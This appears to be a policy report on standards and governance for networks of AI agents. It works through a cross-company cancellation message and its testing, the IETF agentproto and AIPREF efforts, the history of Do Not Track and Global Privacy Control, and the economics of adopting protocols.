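| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | Share of public contracts that include such terms | Governments, insurers and large buyers |

All five areas can be measured, but the measures mostly track effort. For example, every agent could carry an ID while travellers kept losing money. The areas are means to an end, so people need to agree on an outcome before they can tell whether work in these areas is succeeding.

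Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, examines the society of agents as a whole instead. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources, set and pursue collective goals, coordinate its members, and preserve its core values. Ruan splits each of these four functions into four, which gives sixteen institutions that an agent society should have, including a legislature, a judiciary and a system of education. Splitting each institution into four again gives 64 yes-or-no indicators. Ruan finds at most 19% of them, about 12, in OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, and the services around it. Goal-setting and the preservation of values are the weakest areas, and Ruan finds the same pattern in the wider infrastructure, including MCP and A2A.

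The count out of 64 records whether institutions exist but gives little indication of whether they work. Ruan calls the 19% potential capacity because nothing connects the institutions to one another. The score also depends on Parsons being right about what societies need, and on giving a court the same weight as any other item. Ruan accepts the objection that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles, but answers that the design specifies what to build and does not predict that agents will obey. The count is useful as a checklist of what is missing, but no one is clearly responsible for pursuing it as an objective, since no existing body has the job of building sixteen institutions.

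*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) makes the third and much smaller proposal, that the various standards efforts share one principle, verifiable human delegation. For any action, people should be able to establish which agent acted, for whom, with what permission and for how long, and the person who gave the permission should be able to withdraw it. A tester can check each of these for a single transaction. Some groups that could act on the proposal are already working on related problems. MCP's maintainers are developing an authorisation framework, and engineers have brought proposals on delegation to the IETF.

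This makes it the most practical of the three, but it leaves a lot out. Komaitis and Chowdhury themselves warn that if nobody has decided how to divide responsibility along the chain, it may be technically possible to trace an action to its source without anyone being accountable for it. A failure that nobody authorised can also happen when every delegation is valid. For example, when thousands of agents rush from one cheap hotel to the next, each has permission for its own booking.

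### Turning a principle into a test

Almost anyone would agree to the objective "Agents must not harm third parties", but a programmer can't implement it without knowing which harms count, who the third parties are and when the duty has been met. A better approach is to choose one harm and work out these details for it.

Suppose the traveller books the hotel, and the hotel's agent asks a transport service to have a driver meet her flight. She then cancels the trip. If the cancellation reaches the hotel but not the transport service, the driver waits at the airport for someone who isn't coming and loses other fares. He never dealt with the traveller or her agent, so he is a third party to their arrangement. A requirement aimed at this harm could be that when a principal cancels a task, every service that received any part of it must stop starting new actions for that task within 60 seconds,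 and must confirm that it has stopped or report that it could not.

The time limit for a cancellation has to apply to the whole chain. If each service may take 15 seconds to pass the message on, a cancellation can take 45 seconds to cross three links and 75 seconds to cross five, so the chain can miss the deadline even when every service meets its own limit. Since nobody knows the length of the chain in advance, the message should carry the final deadline as a clock time, so that each service can calculate how much time is left. Each service also needs to keep a list of the services to which it passed the task, so that it can forward the cancellation to them.

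To test this, an independent tester could set up chains that include some of its own services, cancel 1,000 tasks at random moments, and require at least 990 to stop everywhere in time. If a chain has five links and each works 99% of the time, only about 951 tasks would. Retrying once at each link before the deadline would raise the expected number to more than 999, if the two attempts fail independently. But both attempts will fail if a service is down for an hour, so the tester should also switch some services off and check that the others report that the cancellation didn't reach them. Because an agent can reply "cancelled" and keep working, the tester should also check what its own services are doing.

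If anyone can send a cancellation, a rival hotel or a prankster can ruin other people's trips. Each service therefore has to verify that a cancellation comes from whoever authorised the task, which requires the kind of verifiable delegation that Komaitis and Chowdhury propose.

Several parties would have to act. The maintainers of a protocol can define the cancellation message and its deadline field, and deployers can build both into their agents. A marketplace or payment firm can turn away services that fail the test, but a hotel outside such platforms could ignore the test. Somebody also has to choose the time limit. A group of only booking companies would have reason to prefer a ten-minute limit to a one-minute limit, because slow systems are cheaper to run. Nottingham's rule would favor a shorter limit, since his definition of end users is broad enough to include the driver.

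If the driver has already set out when the message arrives, he loses the time and fuel however quickly everyone else responds. A protocol also can't determine whether the traveller, the hotel or the transport service owes him the fare.

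## Writing a common standard

A cancellation message works only if the traveller's agent, the hotel's agent and the transport service all interpret it the same way, so someone has to publish a single standard that lists and defines the message's fields. Which organisation publishes it affects how soon the standard appears, who can object to it, whether a patent holder can charge for its use, and how easily a government can cite it in law.

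### Four possible venues

A firm can publish its own specification, as Anthropic did with MCP in 2024. An industry foundation can host the text, as the AAIF now does for MCP and A2A. Engineers can also take the work to the IETF or to a formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

| Venue | Speed | Who takes part | Patents | Legal weight |
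|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Fastest, because the firm can publish at will | Outsiders can suggest changes, but the firm decides | The firm chooses the licence | None, unless a contract or law cites the text |
| Industry foundation | New versions within months | Anyone can contribute, but a project's maintainers decide | Open-source licences can cover contributors' patents | None, unless a contract or law cites the text |
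| IETF | Usually years | Anyone, as an individual | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of | Little, though laws and public contracts can cite its standards |
| ISO and ITU | Usually years | National standards bodies at ISO, governments and paying members at the ITU | Owners offer a licence, free or on reasonable terms, or the standard avoids the patent | Greatest, because trade rules favour international standards |

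Patents matter because a standard can push a whole industry towards one technique. If a company reveals a patent on the cancellation message only after thousands of hotels have adopted it, the company can demand fees from all of them. The W3C has the strictest policy of the main internet bodies, because companies in its working groups generally commit to free licences. But such policies don't bind patent holders that didn't take part.

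ISO and ITU standards are also voluntary until a government adopts them. But World Trade Organization rules require member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulator who wants to require proof of who authorised a payment can therefore cite a formal standard more easily than one company's web page.

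MCP shows both the benefit and the drawback of developing a standard quickly. In March 2025 its developers added an optional way for agents to get permission to use restricted servers. It relied on a registration step that many server programmers lacked the expertise to build correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test of servers with such permission systems, 96.6% of which had a flaw in this step. The developers introduced a replacement only eight months later, but kept the old method as a fallback so existing software would still work. A slower process wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem, because the registration standard came from the IETF.

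A standard can also move from one venue to another. In the 1990s, the software company Netscape developed SSL, a proprietary protocol for encrypting web traffic. The IETF later took it over and published a version in 1999 as TLS. MCP or A2A could follow the same path if their maintainers wanted it.

### How TCP/IP displaced OSI

In the 1980s TCP/IP competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols with much stronger official support. ISO and the ITU's predecessor were developing OSI, and the European Community, national telephone administrations and manufacturers including IBM endorsed it. Committees of national delegates tried to specify the protocols completely before anyone had built them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, reconciling so many interests made the specifications too complex for manufacturers to build compatible products easily. TCP/IP's engineers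 instead tested their specifications in working code and revised them as they went.

By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. The web's rapid growth after 1993 then made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace, and American and European requirements to use OSI faded.

The episode is good evidence that official endorsement can't make up for a lack of working products. It is weaker evidence for the IETF's procedures, because the TCP/IP protocols were published in 1981, five years before the IETF existed. TCP/IP also had military funding and an established base of university users. Early testing didn't make it secure, as it had no way to verify a packet's source address. OSI also produced something useful, as the certificates that identify secure websites still use X.509, a format from that effort.

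With agent protocols, the IETF is closer to the position OSI was in. MCP and A2A already have working code and users, so any competing protocol from the IETF would arrive late.

### From draft to standard at the IETF

The IETF's procedure has seven main steps:

1. **Draft.** An engineer posts an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless someone updates it. Anyone can post one, so a draft has no official standing.
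2. **Exploratory meeting.** Supporters request a "birds of a feather" session, or BOF, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. Some sessions only share information, while others test support for a new working group.
3. **Charter.** Supporters write a charter that sets out what the group will and won't do. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, reviews it, invites public comment and decides whether to approve it.
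4. **Working group.** Participants adopt drafts and revise them, mostly on a public mailing list.
5. **Working group last call.** The chairs ask the group for any remaining objections.
6. **IETF last call and approval.** The whole IETF has at least two weeks to comment. The IESG then reviews the text, and a single area director can hold it up until the authors deal with a serious problem.
7. **Publication.** An editor prepares the text and publishes it as a Request for Comments, or RFC.

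The IETF's best-known motto is "rough consensus and running code," but its rules generally don't require an implementation for a Proposed Standard, the stage at which a new standard usually starts. Only promotion to full Internet Standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together.

A charter can change during review, as happened with DAWN, a group on finding AI agents. The draft that the IETF's leaders were reviewing in late August 2026 covered discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between organisations. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dated 22 October, limits discovery across the public internet to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It also excludes ranking and open-ended search. The traveller's agent could use the resulting standard to find the agent of a hotel chain it already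 deals with, but not to look for the best hotel in Lisbon. The narrower scope makes the work easier to finish, but leaves out most of the open tier, in which agents meet as strangers.

The August draft set a target of December 2027 for sending the protocol to the IESG, more than a year after the charter's approval. By comparison, OpenAI began supporting MCP four months after its release.

### What rough consensus means

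Pete Resnick's RFC 7282 (2014) explains how working groups should apply the requirement to answer every objection. A group can address an objection without accommodating it. Chairs should ask who can't live with a proposal, and why, instead of which proposal people like best. Participants often hum for or against an idea, and Resnick treats the hum as the start of a discussion that brings out the objections.

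Suppose 100 engineers want each cancellation to give its deadline as a clock time, and five object that computers' clocks differ, so some services would stop too late. If nobody addresses this objection, the group doesn't have rough consensus, even with 100 supporters. If the group studies the problem and shows that a two-second allowance is enough, it can go ahead even if the five still dislike the design.

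Resnick argues that rough consensus can exist even with five people in favour and 100 against. This could happen if a company sent 100 newcomers to say no without raising any problem the group hadn't already answered. The rule makes it harder to win by packing a room, but it gives the chairs considerable power, because they judge whether an answer is good enough.

### The agentproto meeting

The IETF's main attempt at a protocol for agents began with an informal meeting in Montreal in November 2025. *Agentic AI communications* (IETF, 2026), a post by one of the two organisers, reports that about 125 people attended in person and roughly as many online. It argues that messages between agents, or between agents and tools, need a standard because they often pass between organisations, whereas messages between a person and an agent need much less standardising. In January 2026 the draft charter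 still called for an agent protocol with A2A as its baseline, according to Raggett's (2026) message to a W3C mailing list.

The plan had changed by the time supporters formally requested an exploratory meeting in May. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) proposed a group that would write a new protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework document explaining how to combine it with existing protocols for identity, permissions and transport. The session protocol would sit below MCP and A2A and above the protocols that move the data. The draft charter now also covered communication between people and agents.

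The meeting took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026, and the IETF's attendance list has 368 names. In the supporters' main example, which closely resembled the Lisbon trip, a traveller says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to pass through several companies' systems without disturbing the rest of the booking. The supporters argued that the web's basic protocol, HTTP, can't do this by itself because it treats each request separately.

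The chairs asked for eight shows of hands. The results appear in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI agent from human notes, chat messages and slides.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
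| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants supported forming a group "with this charter" by three to one but rejected the charter's scope by more than three to one. Only 38 people approved the scope, so at least 116 of the 154 who supported forming the group did not. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the supporters, suggested that people may have confused "correct" with "complete". Many may also have wanted a group and expected to fix its charter later.

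The shows of hands were not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list. Only the IESG can charter the group, although *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the meeting had done so.

### The arguments over scope

Several speakers thought the charter tried to do too much. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for a proof of concept, because nobody had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions along a chain. Eliot Lear also considered frameworks risky and recalled one that arguably no one had ever deployed. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new parts that would work, perhaps only an identifier that travels with a task and simple rules for passing it on.

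Ted Hardie described the problem differently. Earlier protocols for internet calls set up a session between two endpoints, but an agent's task moves between companies and devices, and its context has to move with it. For the Lisbon trip, that context would include the dates, the budget and which bookings belong together. Hardie wanted to work out the framework before the protocol, whereas Farrell and Arnaud Taddei opposed having one.

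Other speakers thought the charter left out too much. Altanai Bisht wanted the protocol to carry signals to help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. Pamela Dingle raised revocation, which is harder than starting a session, especially if the agent is no longer available. A "no" on scope could therefore mean the charter was too broad, too narrow or unclear, and the count of 124 doesn't separate these views.

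A few engineers doubted that this work belonged in a protocol. Mark Nottingham, who wrote the IETF document on putting end users first, asked why the programs at each end couldn't manage the context themselves. Richard Barnes noted that the protocols for web pages, email and several other services have no way to pause and resume. Each agent could keep its own record of the trip, but the transport service has to understand a cancellation passed on by the hotel's agent, so at least that message needs a shared definition.

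### Why MCP and A2A developers might not adopt it

Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on a new IETF layer when their protocols already handled sessions and context at scale. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier that agents working towards the same objective can share. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP's next version would remove sessions from the protocol, so that a server could answer each request without remembering earlier ones. This was the opposite of the proposal's direction, and developers who had just removed sessions would need a strong reason to bring them back one layer down.

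Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the supporters, drew the opposite conclusion from MCP's change. He saw MCP's difficulty in combining sessions with large numbers of servers as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Yao, Liu and Krishnan (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* that current protocols handle basic messages and tool access but lack the foundations for open, resilient use across the internet.

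Who the supporters work for may also affect adoption. The nine people who requested the meeting include staff of Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Alibaba and Cisco, but the request lists no one with an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI address. Most of the companies behind the new layer therefore don't employ the developers who would have to build on it. The chairs acknowledged in their slides that the IETF can't order MCP or A2A developers to cooperate.

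The figures on implementation also give some reason for caution. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement the protocols, which resembles OSI's weakness. But only 110 people answered the question about implementing, and many participants probably don't build agent software.

There were also signs of cooperation. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba said that someone from the MCP project had proposed a change to the charter. Trammell suggested defining precisely what a context identifier means and then fitting that definition into A2A and other protocols. Trammell's approach seems more likely to succeed than a completely new layer, since A2A's developers could adopt it without rebuilding their software.

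### Since July

At the end of the meeting, the responsible area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list and encouraged people to keep revising the charter. DAWN's October charter lists agentproto as an example of a working group that DAWN will coordinate with. This is weak evidence that agentproto had been approved, because the charter's writers may only have expected approval. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, but it is unclear whether agentproto held a session there or has received a charter.

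### Work at the W3C, ITU and NIST

The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group has been working on similar problems for longer. It published first drafts of a protocol and its use cases in August 2025 (W3C mailing-list archive). Its December meeting focused on how agents can prove their identity across platforms (Chang, 2025). Anyone can join a W3C community group, but its reports are not W3C standards unless a formal working group takes them up.

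Bucknall and colleagues report that the ITU has begun developing standards for AI agents. ISO's existing work, done through a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers AI more generally. These bodies could eventually give agent rules the legal weight that the IETF lacks, but OSI's history suggests they would do better to adopt protocols that already work than to design their own.

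The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST doesn't regulate companies, though its guidance often reaches them through federal purchasing. The initiative has so far supported a concept paper on agents' identity and permissions and a request for public comments on agent security. Its stated aims include trusted adoption of agents and American dominance in technology. The second aim may make other countries hesitate to accept its standards, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is developing its own agent standards.

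In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect, given how many groups could write rival standards for the same thing. Within the IETF, for instance, one group handles publishers' preferences about AI use of their content, while another, Web Bot Auth, develops ways for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

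Dividing the work this way can leave gaps between groups. DAWN's charter excludes managing agents' identities and deciding which agents to trust. Agentproto's supporters planned to leave identity and permissions to two existing IETF groups, WIMSE and OAuth. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out in Vienna that those groups define credentials that expire, but an investigator may need to know months later who was responsible for an agent. He asked whether agentproto would identify lasting ownership as a gap or assume that another group was handling it, and the minutes record no answer.

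## When rivals cannot agree on a standard

Most of the engineers who disputed agentproto's scope still wanted some kind of standard. Agreement is much harder when one participant earns more without a standard.

### Why talks stall

A company has reason to accept a standard only if it expects to do better with the standard than with no agreement. Suppose a large booking platform, an association of hotels and a group of agent developers are negotiating the cancellation standard. The platform already has a private cancellation system, which is part of the reason hotels list their rooms there. The table shows invented yearly profits in millions of euros.

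| Party | No agreement | Full standard | Full standard with side payments | Narrower standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Booking platform | 10 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Hotels | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent developers | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

The full standard would add €6 million overall, but the platform would lose €3 million, so it has a reason to prevent agreement. It can do this by staying in the talks and bringing a new objection to every meeting. It then keeps the €3 million for each year the talks last and uses only a few engineers' time. If it walked out, the others might finish without it or ask a regulator to step in. Even if the group's chairs overruled its objections, the hotels would gain far less from a standard that the largest platform ignored.

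Changing one payoff can make agreement possible. If a law fined the platform €4 million a year until it supported a common cancellation message, its profit without agreement would fall from €10 million to €6 million, so it would prefer the €7 million it would earn under the standard. The hotels and the developers could also each pay the platform €2 million a year, which would leave all three better off than they are now. Or the group could limit the standard to the cancellation message and let each company handle refunds its own way. Everyone would still gain, but the total would be €2 million lower than with the full standard.

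Real negotiators have to guess these figures, and they have an incentive to exaggerate their losses. A stall doesn't prove bad faith, because a sincere objector and a company trying to delay can raise the same objection.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting. When a user switched it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent. "DNT: 0" meant that the user accepted tracking, and no line meant that the user had expressed no preference. The signal did not block tracking itself, so it worked only if the websites and advertising companies that received it honored it.

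Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in December 2010, and Mozilla added the setting to its Firefox browser early in 2011. That September the W3C set up a working group to write two documents, one defining the signal and the other what a company had to do on receiving it. The signal's format was comparatively easy to define, and the group spent most of its effort on what compliance meant.

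Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing histories to choose which adverts to show them, but they wanted to keep collecting much of the same data for purposes such as market research and product development. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting and keeping most of it, with narrow exceptions for needs such as security and billing. No text left both sides better off than having no standard at all. Advertisers preferred no standard to a strict one. Many advocates felt the same about a weak one, because companies could claim to respect Do Not Track while still building up records of people's browsing.

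Agreement seemed closer in February 2012, when the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal. In May Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the signal by default. Advertisers had expected the promise to apply to the minority of people who changed a setting, but it could now apply to most users of a major browser. The alliance told its members that they didn't have to honour a signal sent by default. Roy Fielding, an Adobe engineer who was co-editing the signal's specification, wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server program, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

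In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposed text. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had argued for strict limits, resigned later that month, and the alliance left in September. The remaining members continued for more than five years and got both documents to the stage at which the W3C invites companies to try out a specification, but few companies did. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published the documents as notes, which don't have the status of standards.

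Advertisers lost little by letting the talks run on or by leaving them, because outside pressure was weak. Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a Do Not Track bill in 2011 and again in 2013, but Congress passed neither. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal, so a company could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

### How Global Privacy Control gained legal force

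A coalition of publishers, browser makers and privacy groups launched a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. The browser again adds one line to each request, "Sec-GPC: 1". This time a law already defined what the recipient had to do. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since January 2020, gives residents the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. Regulations that the state's attorney general issued in August 2020 require businesses to treat a signal from a user's browser as a valid request not to sell.

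The attorney general enforced the rule against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million. Sephora had let other companies collect data about its customers in return for advertising and analytics services. The attorney general considered this a sale, and alleged that Sephora had not told customers or acted on their Global Privacy Control signals. A later California law requires browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from 1 January 2027.

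The two signals are technically almost the same, but California attached legal consequences to ignoring Global Privacy Control, and the coalition behind it asked for less. The signal is mainly an instruction not to sell or share data, so a business may still collect data about its own visitors. Businesses have to honor it only where a law requires them to, which so far means California and a number of other US states. Agent protocols could follow the same order. A legislature could first create a duty to stop work when a customer cancels, and name a standard cancellation message as one valid way to trigger that duty.

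### AIPREF

The IETF's AI Preferences group has been trying since January 2025 to define how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their work. Its charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, requires it to produce a vocabulary of preferences, ways of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes technical enforcement and auditing, so recipients could ignore these signals just as advertisers ignored Do Not Track.

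Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to following machine-readable preferences (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Their commitment makes a standard more useful to publishers, but it also gives every side more reason to fight over each definition.

#### The failed last call

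The group seemed nearly finished in July 2025, when one of the vocabulary's editors told an IETF meeting that few issues were left. The chairs had set September as the deadline and asked for final objections that month. According to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants then raised fundamental objections. The most important was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a publisher who refused "AI" might unintentionally disappear from search results.

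At a meeting in Zürich in October, participants worked out a vocabulary based on purposes: producing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), generating AI output, and search. But in November the group was effectively "back to square one", with a new deadline of August 2026, according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record that the IETF does not treat as authoritative.

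Participants at the November meeting also failed to agree on a catch-all category called "automated processing". Its supporters wanted publishers to be able to refuse uses that nobody had thought of yet. Lila Bailey objected that the category would also cover screen readers and captioning tools, which people with disabilities depend on and which have little to do with AI training. Both sides had a good point, and neither was obviously stalling.

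#### The missed milestone

By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the contested terms from the vocabulary and were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product". At that month's IETF meeting, in a session that ended after 25 minutes, Mark Nottingham, one of the two chairs, said the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

Points that looked settled kept changing. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) records a poll of the room that showed a strong preference for defining AI training broadly, to cover AI models in general. But *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), dated 19 August, covers only models that generate content. It has two categories, training and search, and opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

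The group was also due to send its finished documents to the IESG for approval in August, but it missed that date. The September 2026 version by Keller and Thomson carries the same notice and adds a third category, "AI use", which means feeding content to an already trained generative model. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025), an update from the organisation where one of the editors works, reports that a dispute over a similar category led the chairs to narrow the scope in the summer of 2025. That category returned in October 2025 as "AI output" and was gone by March 2026.

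AI use is also the category that matters most for agents. The traveller's agent reads hotels' web pages to compare rooms, and some hotels may want to refuse this use. The September text exempts content that the user provides directly, but the editors have not decided whether pasting in a web address counts. Participants in November 2025 could not say where the duty to respect a preference ends when one company's agent passes content to another's.

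#### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a signal that the group had not agreed on. Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, specified it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. The signal uses robots.txt, the file where a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should avoid. Operators currently have to name each company's crawler separately. Kelley's design lets them name AI training as a purpose instead and list the pages they want to keep out of it.

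Microsoft will start honouring the signal on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year, as Rijo reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). OpenAI aims to honour it within months, and Anthropic has begun building support but has given no date. Cooper, who once chaired the IETF and takes part in AIPREF's discussions, thinks the signal could become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

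The companies agreed by narrowing the scope, as in the last column of the invented table. They borrowed AIPREF's working definition of training, the area where the group had made the most progress, and left out the rest. Cooper notes that the signal has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft together have almost the whole search market. Publishers therefore have no simple way to declare that they allow search but not training, and no general way to refuse AI use.

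A regulator has had more effect on that question. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began consulting in January 2026 on requirements for Google's search business. Search Engine Journal reports that on the same day Google said it was "exploring" ways for websites to opt out of AI features in search, and that by March it was "developing" them. By June the authority had made the requirement binding and Google was testing the control, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google might have built the control anyway, but the timing suggests that the threat of an order gave it more reason to act.

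#### Where the group stands

AIPREF was still working on its standard in early December 2026, 23 months after it began. Cooper considers the definition of training close to settled and the definition of search mostly agreed for now, while AI use remains contentious. Before the November sessions in San Francisco, the chairs asked members about another meeting in February 2027, so they evidently didn't expect to finish in November. The group has stalled on AI use, but it is making progress on training and search, though late.

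On 25 November, Nottingham (2026) announced in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* that the chairs would treat sustained arguments about competition law as out of scope and disruptive. Participants are to take such concerns to the IETF's lawyers instead. The rule is understandable, since engineers can't judge legal claims and long arguments about them use up meeting time. But a publisher's payoff depends heavily on whether it can afford to leave Google's search results, and the group now can't discuss at length the market power that makes some members hard to persuade.

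### Early signs and remedies

Both groups gave warnings long before they missed their deadlines. Every remedy in the table has drawbacks, and the ones with the smallest drawbacks are available only early on.

| Stage | Early sign | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the charter | Participants agree on a signal but not on what its recipients must do | Agree on the meaning first, or leave it to the law | A later start, or a signal with no force until a law passes |
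| Drafting | The group reopens points it had settled, or moves only at meetings | Publish the agreed parts and drop the rest | The dropped parts may matter most to the weaker side |
| Last call | Fundamental objections appear for the first time | Ask the main implementers and critics for written positions months earlier | More work for volunteers, and an early veto for large firms |
| After a missed deadline | The group sets a new date, but nobody's incentives have changed | Change a payoff through law or payment, or set a date on which the group closes | Slow legislation, rewards for holding out, or the loss of a nearly finished text |
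| Rival deployment | Large companies launch their own version | Adopt it as a starting point and amend it | Companies learn that going around the group works |

The chairs usually drop the contested parts because they can do so without anyone's help. AIPREF shows the drawback. At the April meeting, publishers' representatives cited data indicating that crawling to supply AI answers was replacing search traffic and reducing the number of readers sent to small websites. A standard that covered only training would do little about this, and companies that had accepted it would have less reason to return to negotiate over AI use.

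A closing date works only if the party causing the delay would dislike what happens next. The platform in the invented example would welcome the group's closure unless a regulator were ready to act. If the Do Not Track effort had ended early, legislators would at least have learned sooner that the industry would not solve the problem voluntarily.

Side payments are harder to arrange in a standards body than in the table, because the hotels would have to agree on who pays and the platform could demand more each year. Payment in kind may be more practical. For example, the group could start from the platform's existing message format, which would save the platform the cost of rebuilding its software.

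### Can a stall be better than a bad standard?

Some participants would rather have no AIPREF standard than a broad one. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public web pages as a central value of an open internet. Journalists and researchers use this access to report news and find security flaws. In November 2025 some participants also argued that legislators, not a technical body, should weigh publishers' interests against users'.

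The draft vocabulary gives some reason for this worry. When two statements about the same content conflict, the most restrictive one applies by default, so one refusal overrides any number of permissions. Keller and Thomson leave recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference, and existing legal exceptions still apply. But a cautious library might obey every refusal to avoid a lawsuit, while a less scrupulous company might ignore them all. If regulators wrote an overly broad category into law, correcting it could take years.

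Do Not Track offers some support for waiting. If the W3C had approved the advertisers' text in 2013, companies could have pointed to an official standard that allowed most of their data collection, and California might have found it harder to demand more. This is speculation, though, and the wait definitely harmed users. People who turned the setting on in 2011 got very little protection from it, and Californians waited until 2020 for a signal that businesses had to obey.

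Waiting also lets others settle the question. While AIPREF debated, four companies chose a design that suited them, and websites will start changing their files to match it. The fair comparison is therefore between the draft and what large companies or regulators are likely to do without it, including the effects on people outside the group. For the driver waiting at Lisbon airport, a weak rule that gave services ten minutes to act on a cancellation would be better than no common rule, as long as the group could shorten the limit later. It could be worse than no rule if a law then protected every company that met the limit from having to pay him.

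## Getting firms to follow a voluntary standard

If a standards group finishes the cancellation message, hotels, airlines and transport services will still have to build it into their systems. Some that do will break the rules, for instance by replying "cancelled" and continuing the job. The IETF and the W3C can't order a company to adopt a standard or fine it for a breach. Even so, Chrome now loads almost every web page over an encrypted connection, and browser makers have forced several companies to stop certifying websites.

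### Four upgrades and how far they spread

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. IPv6 provides far more numerical addresses than the older system, IPv4. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers to domain name lookups, so computers can detect forged ones. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce routes to it. Other networks can then reject false announcements, which would send traffic to the wrong place.

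| Standard | Published | Recent share |
|---|---:|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
| IPv6 | 1998 | 50% of Google's users, or 42% of internet users on a weighted estimate (April 2026) |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | 7% for signing and 36% for checking (2025) |
| RPKI | 2012 | 67% of routes signed (June 2026), but only 27% of measured points reject false ones (February 2026) |

These shares measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) counts page loads in Google's browser. Google's IPv6 figure covers people who use its services. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific, instead weights each economy by its estimated number of internet users (*Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). The DNSSEC rates come from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The RPKI signing rate comes from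 Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), and the rejection rate from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

### When adopting pays

In a simple model, a firm that adopts a standard gains 20 times the share of firms already using it, and pays a cost of 10. If *s* is that share, adopting pays when

20*s* > 10, or *s* > 50%.

When 40% of firms use the standard, the benefit of adopting it is 8, which is less than the cost, so no other firm joins and existing users have a reason to give it up. At 60% the benefit is 12, which is more than the cost, so every remaining firm gains by joining. One standard could therefore end up with almost every firm and an equally good one with almost none, depending only on how many firms started with each. If free tools cut the cost to 2, adopting is worthwhile when 20*s* > 2, meaning more than 10% of firms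 use the standard.

Another option is to penalise firms that stay out. If adopting costs 10 and the penalty is 4, a firm benefits from adopting when 20*s* + 4 > 10, that is, when *s* is above 30%. A government can also raise *s* directly by ordering its own agencies to adopt.

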